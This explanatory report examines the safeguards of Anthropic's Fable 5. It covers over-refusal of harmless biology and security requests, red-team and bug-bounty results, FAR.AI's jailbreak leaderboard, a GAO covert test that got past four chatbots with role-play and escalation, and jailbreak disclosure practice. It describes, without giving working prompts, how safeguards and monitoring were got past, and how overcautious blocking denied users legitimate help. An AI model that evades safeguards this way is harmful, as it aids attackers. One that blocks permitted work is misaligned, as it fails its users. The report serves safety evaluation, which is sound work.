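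The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the stricter setting would stop an average of 4.5 more harmful requests and block about 15,550 more harmless ones for each. Almost all blocked requests would then be harmless, even though the classifier had not changed.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a harmless request by mistake, a weaker model answers it, which does less harm than a refusal. This makes a wide margin easier to defend on Fable 5 than on a model that simply refuses. The fallback helps less when the user chose Fable 5 because the weaker model couldn't do the job.

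Moving the threshold lets through fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, or the reverse. A classifier that better distinguishes the two can reduce both errors. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, terrorism and serious crime, measures both by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Its risk score is the average share of items on a harm checklist that a model's answers meet, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

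The scores for older models show the trade-off at the extremes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 12.96 and refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.39 and refused 0.49%. But OpenAI's o3 did better on both measures than Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a risk score of 16.01 against 30.41 and over-refusal of 7.42% against 13.16%. A model that refuses many harmless requests is therefore not necessarily as safe as it could be at that refusal rate.

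### What Fable 5's users lost

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session usually contains several requests, so the share of requests affected was probably lower. If every session had ten requests and blocks were random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. The blocks were not random, however, since people in a few professions met them constantly and most people rarely did.

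Security researchers complained within days. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." Her example was reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic classed secure coding as benign in a list it published a few weeks later, so this was a false positive by its own standard.

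Biology users had similar trouble. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. According to the article, Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

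These are anecdotes, and people post about the blocks that annoy them. A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, is more systematic. The testers gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%.

The safeguards blocked questions only in biology, chemistry and medicine. They stopped all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They also stopped 9 of the 15 college chemistry questions and 8 of the 15 on college medicine. With so few questions per subject, the difference between biology and virology could be chance. But the classifier was blocking ordinary coursework, at least on the day of the test.

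None of the 15 computer security questions triggered a block, which seems to contradict Palmiotti's complaint about "any request". But the questions tested textbook knowledge, and the cybersecurity classifiers may react mainly to code and practical tasks. That would fit the July list, which classes education and general descriptions of cyber activity as benign.

Overblocking also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the system flagged science questions and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The system recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators had to compare models both on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and on tasks where Opus 4.8 supplied some or all of the answer.

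Anthropic had warned developers that it tuned the safeguards for robustness first and that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. Waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Releasing without them was a good trade for users outside the affected fields but a poor one for biologists.

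### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it blocked most biology on Fable 5 because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research outside that set, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

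On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

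If the 85% figure is right, most of the earlier biology blocks gave very little protection. Anthropic's announcement does not include a figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses. In the invented example above, outsiders know that the 79,920 has fallen sharply but not whether the 5 misses have increased. The check that the classifier would "generally trigger" on dangerous material is some reassurance, but the classifier could pass it even if misses rose from 5 to 15.

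Cybersecurity blocks became more common in routine coding when Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5's return in July, but they have since fallen as well. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. It described the change as a reduction in false positives, but part of it came from allowing vulnerability discovery, which Anthropic had earlier meant to block.

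The trend continued with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's early count showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The September cybersecurity figure covers only Claude Code, while the November one also covers two other products. If both measured the same thing, only about 16 of every 100 original cybersecurity blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

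### Who decides that a bypass is minor

Anthropic draws the line, operates the classifiers and judges how serious each bypass is. Critics can object that this lets it call any embarrassing bypass minor by saying that whatever the jailbreak exposed was inside the safety margin. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to do so, since a minor bypass gives less reason to take the product off sale.

The order of events partly supports this objection. On 30 June Anthropic judged that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was minor. It published its detailed list of four classes only afterwards, so outsiders had no comparably detailed standard at the time. The two posts also differ in emphasis. The June post gives vulnerability finding as an example of the ambiguous requests that the classifiers block, while the July list puts easier vulnerability finding in a class where Anthropic expects to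 allow many requests.

Once a line is public, other people can test claims about it. If Anthropic classes a bypass as minor because other models can find the same flaws, a researcher who has the code can check this by giving it to those models. Users can also compare a blocked request with the class of requests defined as benign, as with Suiche's request for secure code. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks uses the same comparison with existing tools, so others could challenge errors there too.

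At launch, a hidden safeguard weakened Fable 5's help with building other advanced AI models. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised the practice as a misuse of the word "safety", and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the silent changes with a classifier like those for other topics.

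Publishing the list only partly resolves the objection. Anthropic notes that the list describes its current intentions and may change, so a fair judgment has to use the version in force when the bypass occurred. Terms such as "widely available" and "not easily found" are open to dispute, and the list doesn't specify which low-risk requests fall inside the safety margin. Outsiders can therefore more easily test whether a jailbreak exposed anything dangerous than whether Anthropic meant to block the request.

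## How safeguards are tested and what a failed search for jailbreaks shows

Red-teamers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. If they get an AI model to give help that its developer meant to block, they have proved that a bypass exists. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because someone with more time or another method might still succeed. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before launch. How much this proves depends on who searched, what they attacked and what they would have counted as a success.

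### What testers measure

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, uses a related measure called the resilience gap. This is how far a model's safety score on a standard benchmark drops when testers apply publicly known jailbreaks. A small drop may mean that the safeguards are strong, but the score also drops little if the model already answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so readers need the starting score as well.

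An average success rate can hide how much each jailbreak unblocks. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on the same 100 harmful requests. If each jailbreak works on one request, the success rate is 1%. The rate is also 1% if one jailbreak works on all 100 requests and the other 99 never work. An attacker would much prefer the second case, so testers also measure breadth, the share of requests that one jailbreak unblocks.

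Testers may also estimate the time or money needed to find a jailbreak. This is probably the most useful measure for a developer that, like Anthropic, accepts that some jailbreak exists and tries to make finding it slow or expensive. But the estimate depends heavily on who is searching. An expert with a library of old attacks may need an hour to find a jailbreak that would take a newcomer a month, and if the expert publishes the technique, everyone else can use it without having to search.

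### Testing the model separately from its safeguards

Anthropic tested Mythos 5's cyber capabilities with all safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block, so bypassing those safeguards gives a user at most the difference in capability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

That difference varies by task. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards running its own code when given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 reached 78% of the available milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore help someone much more with writing exploits than with reproducing flaws that others have described.

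Safeguard tests need tasks that the model could complete if nothing stopped it. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model wasn't good enough. Anthropic designed tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, including exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. A failure therefore suggests that the model refused or a safeguard blocked it. But a success doesn't show that the attacker has access to Mythos 5's full ability, since an older model could have done the same task.

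### Fable 5's tests before launch

Some of the testers in Anthropic's system card attacked Fable 5, while others attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards much like Fable 5's.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
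| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
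| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The bug bounty's 1,000 hours come from the public competition, which Anthropic ran with the red-teaming company Gray Swan. Participants faced the classifier used on Fable 5 and a probe that Anthropic trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds of estimated effort, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. Both successes were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each needed changes specific to the task.

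The private competition used Fable 5 itself and attracted far fewer attempts, partly because Anthropic verified who could take part. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and that they couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A paying customer could write software to do both until Anthropic closed the account.

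Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests. The red-teamer tried to lead each target model through short cyber tasks, and it could rewind the conversation. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Every model faced the same attacker, so the drop is good evidence that the new safeguards are stronger. But Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its automated red-teamers. If those attacks resembled the ones in the test, the 5% understates how often an unfamiliar attack would work.

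The UK AI Security Institute reported the most worrying results. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps with its software tools, but they couldn't reliably make it complete a long task. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched.

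The unnamed partner attacked the same launch safeguards and got no harmful answers to single requests. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the partner used 30 public jailbreaks, while the institute's experts developed their own attack. Safeguards that hold the success rate of public jailbreaks to 0% are useful against someone who copies a prompt from a forum, but the institute's result shows that skilled attackers could do better within a day.

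Other outside testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs used custom software and repeated attempts to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed this approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established techniques to try to obtain ransomware, but failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of the work as well as to risky keywords.

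Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards roughly met this standard on long tasks, at least in the short time the UK institute had to test them, but they lasted a few hours on single questions.

### What the developers' reports leave out

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* listed the US government among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. The system card's section on these tests includes the UK institute's findings but mentions no US government tester, so readers can't learn from it what the US testers tried or how far they got. Anthropic later reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, had tested both the original and the revised safeguards and found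 them "extraordinarily strong".

The total of thousands of hours is also hard to interpret because it combines work by people with different skills and tools, and some of that work targeted Opus 4.8. An hour from a bounty participant who can't automate anything is worth much less than one from an expert team with full access.

Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and later that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. These statements don't show whether the newer safeguards did better, because a jailbreak's severity depends on more than how many tasks it unblocks. A jailbreak could unblock most cyber tasks and still be graded below critical, the top grade.

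OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra leave out the classifiers, so they don't show how hard it is to get harmful help from the product customers use. Anthropic included its classifiers but published less about how well training alone would resist a cyber jailbreak. Its automated red-teamer completed most of its tasks with Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers blocking cyber requests, and this suggests that training alone would do poorly.

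### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers, so it can compare them in a way no single company can. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies described a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. The recipe has to help a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so getting one toxic answer isn't enough.

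Davies reported that the time needed to find such a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. He credits the increase to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The institute nonetheless broke every system it had tested. The talk dates from around the release of GPT-5, long before Fable 5, but this record should affect how people interpret later results. When a team that has always succeeded fails in a short test, the most likely reason is that it needed more time.

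The institute warned against comparing times like the earlier 7 hours and the few hours and two days it spent on Fable 5. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools, so some of the time presumably went into work that it won't have to repeat. It also hadn't completed a jailbreak of Fable 5, which could have taken another day or many more weeks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models

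Companies' own reports are hard to compare because their methods differ. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, avoided this problem in summer 2026 by running the same attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 67 techniques they collected, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Some techniques carry the harmful request, and others disguise it, add pressure or follow up on the model's first answer. These can combine into more than 100 million different attacks.

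The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They tested these combinations in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were broader requests with an obviously harmful purpose.

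Running every attack on every request was impractical, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least 4, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. The first stage should miss few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests.

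| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

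On the weaker models, the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks far more often than random attacks were. The share was 77% for the expert and about 6% for random attacks on Grok 4.5, and 46% and under 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But both methods tended to succeed on the same models and in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two models and five domains. A cheap random search is therefore a good way for a developer to find where its safeguards are weakest.

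Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. With expert-chosen attacks, they found ten in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. A developer can evidently fix one domain while leaving others exposed.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the cost of building it. Timm and colleagues treat them as a relative measure of difficulty. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24 and describes the overall difference between models as more than a hundredfold.

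The success counts alone support a smaller difference. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, which is at least 21 times lower than Grok 4.5's 6.3%. The rest of the difference in cost must come from other parts of the calculation, probably including each model's cost per attempt.

FAR.AI asked questions in a chat format and didn't give the models tools or multi-step hacking tasks. This makes its definition of "universal" easier to meet than Anthropic's in one respect. A jailbreak that got answers to 75% of the single cyber questions would count as universal for FAR.AI even if it couldn't get the model to carry out a real attack. The UK institute's early jailbreak of Fable 5 might have qualified, depending on how often it worked. Even then, Anthropic could accurately report that nobody had unblocked most or all cyber tasks.

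The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. They argue that jailbreaks barely reduce the abilities of recent models. Research on the jailbreak tax supports this for short questions but not yet for long tasks. Some of the 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 may therefore have produced confident but wrong answers, though the ranking would change only if nearly all of them did.

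FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. By then Anthropic had added a classifier to the version it launched in June, so FAR.AI's result is not direct evidence about the safeguards in place at launch.

FAR.AI uses its results to define a minimum standard, which is that a model should withstand common attacks that other developers already know how to stop. If a model fails, its developer hasn't adopted defences that competitors use in their products. A pass is much less informative, and Timm and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't make a model secure.

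### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators ran the test in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). On each platform, they tried to get help planning either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

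All four platforms resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards of each with familiar techniques, including role-play and gradual escalation. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The models were consumer versions from that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The test doesn't cover Fable 5, which came out in June.

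With one trial per platform, the GAO could not rank the companies, and it agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Even if the four successes were independent trials with the same chance of success, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47% (0.05^(1/4)). But one success on each platform was enough to show that determined users could get past all four companies' safeguards.

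The GAO's results for Claude and ChatGPT don't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The GAO tested other versions, and its investigators needed only enough answers for one plan, whereas FAR.AI required a single attack to work on most of a long list. The investigators could also change their approach after each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks were written in advance and couldn't be adapted.

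The platforms' contribution is less clear. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and some of the chatbots' answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps. OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. Its test shows that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain.

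OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This is weak evidence of better protection against a person, because an investigator who got one of those refusals would have tried something else, as the investigators did in the spring.

The test also gives rare evidence about monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A developer that relies on catching attackers partway through an attack would need to act faster.

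### What zero successes can show

A failed search limits how common successful attacks can be among attacks of the kind the testers tried. Suppose each attack independently has the same chance p of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that n attacks all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% if p is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on p. For FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Fable 5, the bound is about 0.2%.

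One person chose 500 of the attacks, so those aren't a random sample. The 1,000 random attacks alone give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks. If there were 100 million possible attacks, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Nothing suggests that Fable 5 has that many, but the test can't rule it out.

The 1,500 attacks also weren't independent, because FAR.AI built them all on 23 core strategies, and variations on one strategy are likely to fail together. If success depended entirely on the core strategy, the test would amount to 23 trials and the upper bound would be about 12%. The disguises and other additions clearly affect the outcome too, so the evidence is equivalent to somewhere between 23 and 1,500 independent trials.

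Testers can also miss successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI used AI systems to grade the answers and compared their grades with human judgments on 600 examples. The AI graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If these rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold on average.

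For cyberattacks, where the graders missed 11.4% of successes, a jailbreak would have to work on roughly 85% of requests to be scored at the 75% threshold. The graders probably miss partial answers more often than complete ones, so they would miss fewer of a very good jailbreak's successes than these averages suggest. Still, a result of "no universal jailbreaks" in this test is closer to ruling out only nearly perfect jailbreaks than the 75% threshold implies.

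The ranking of the four models holds despite these problems. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the expert's attacks would have had a 46% chance of success. Even if the 500 attacks amounted to only 23 independent trials, the chance of no successes would be less than one in a million. The graders' errors don't explain the difference either, because the same graders found hundreds of jailbreaks in the other two models.

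The bigger weakness is that attackers can use methods that aren't on FAR.AI's list. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which software tries a prompt and revises it based on the response. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models but would have cost too much to run at this scale. Attackers who want help with one valuable task don't have that problem, because they need to break only one model.

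The tests of Opus 4.8 show how much a fixed list can miss. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's automated red-teamer, which could rewind and try again, completed 57% of its cyber tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The two tests used different tasks, and some of Anthropic's were simple and had legitimate uses, so the results don't contradict each other. But FAR.AI's results alone gave no reason to think that Opus 4.8 was much easier to misuse than Fable 5.

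A similar calculation works for hours of searching. If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour, then h hours of searching without success give a 95% lower bound of about h/3 hours on the average time needed to find one. For the public bug bounty's 1,000 hours, the bound is about 330 hours, which ten people could work in a week.

The chance isn't really constant, and the 330 hours come from bounty participants who worked on Opus 4.8 without API access. A criminal group with better tools might need less time, and the UK institute's progress within three days suggests that a skilled team would. But Anthropic can patch a weakness or close an account during the search, and a bound that treats the target as fixed doesn't account for this.

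## How a discovered jailbreak is reported and graded

The details of a working jailbreak can help the developer fix the model, but an attacker could also use them immediately. In software security, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publishes. AI developers have adopted parts of this practice, but in the summer of 2026 many finders still had nowhere to send a report, and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

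### From a working prompt to a fix

A useful jailbreak report includes the full prompts and answers, the date, the model that answered, and the number of attempts behind each success. A screenshot of an exploit that Fable 5 seems to have written proves little, because the safeguards may have blocked the request and passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8, which then wrote the exploit. The date matters because Anthropic changed the classifiers between the June launch and the July return. The number of attempts matters because a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it, a point Kumari attributes to Microsoft in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks.

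The developer then tries to reproduce the result. It has to check that the technique works reliably and that the output does what it appears to do, since code that looks like an exploit may not run. If only a few outputs work, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so Anthropic counts the jailbreak as less serious.

A common fix is to train a classifier on examples of the jailbreak technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5's return blocked the technique behind the June withdrawal in "over 99% of cases". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique.

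Publication comes last because criminals also read about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking. Even after a fix, publishing the full prompt can be risky, because it may still work on another company's model. The finder would need to warn other companies first, but some reporting programmes make it unclear whether that is legal.

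### Where a researcher can send a report

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered concrete routes for someone who had discovered a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

| Developer and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement; the finder may tell other affected developers and may publish once Anthropic and the finder agree on timing |
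| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Anthropic must accept the participant, who signs a confidentiality agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty | OpenAI must accept the participant, who signs an agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No field for describing the technique, and no promise of action |
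| SpaceXAI | Email address | No stated commitment to respond |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots, some with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One email doesn't show how the company treats every report, but a report this serious should have received a reply from a person.

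Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The speed of Anthropic's fix in June supports their view, at least for a single known technique. Google may still be right that the underlying weakness takes long-term work to fix, since developers keep having to block new techniques.

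A finder also takes a legal risk. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks, which many companies exclude from their security programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers prefer not to acknowledge reports because a written record of a reported danger could later help someone who sues them for negligence. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and understaffed safety teams would also explain the lack of response.

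Confidentiality agreements have the good purpose of stopping a finder from publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed. But the agreements in the weapons programmes have no end date, and they leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some capable people may already be staying away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user with relevant interests wrote that the agreement was "a lot to ask".

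Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open treatment of cybersecurity to the pressure it came under after the June withdrawal. The timing is consistent with this, since the HackerOne programme opened when Fable 5 returned. Apart from reputation, one reason to keep biology more closed is that nobody can recall a leaked recipe for a pathogen, whereas companies can patch a software flaw after it leaks. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret indefinitely, but it is a weaker reason to hide that someone found a jailbreak or how long the fix took.

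Anthropic doesn't pay for jailbreaks reported through its open channel, and only people it has accepted can take part in its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, on every kind of severe harm. Confidentiality agreements would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but a person who found a jailbreak could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Each developer would publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. If the finder disputed a grade, an independent expert could review it. A developer that overruled the expert would need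 approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers took a step towards such a clearinghouse with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT center's process.

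A clearinghouse would handle jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which no single developer's programme handles well. But attackers would have a strong reason to break into it, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. It would also depend on the developers' cooperation, because only they can change the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to disclose how much they use it. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the current system well and may also have a professional interest in what replaces it.

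### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Some people who find jailbreaks announce them publicly instead. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for doing so, claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic denied it. Such disagreements can arise even when both sides have seen the same answer. A user may count any output that looks forbidden as a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic would discount an answer that came from Opus 4.8 and treat a request inside the safety margin as minor. To settle the dispute, a third party would need the complete exchange and a record of which model produced each part.

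In July Pliny claimed to have a universal technique, which he withheld. This keeps it from attackers but also prevents anyone else from testing it. The claim's meaning is uncertain too, because testers define "universal" differently. Neither of his two claims is a sound basis for estimating how well the safeguards work.

There is somewhat better evidence for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave's organisation had recently found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol using its fixed list of attacks, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's weakness. But a jailbreak can be universal regardless of how useful the model's help is. OpenAI gave some defenders the same model without its usual cyber guardrails, and comparing the jailbroken model with that version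 would show how much of the restricted ability the jailbreak unlocked.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026), so that companies and governments can discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

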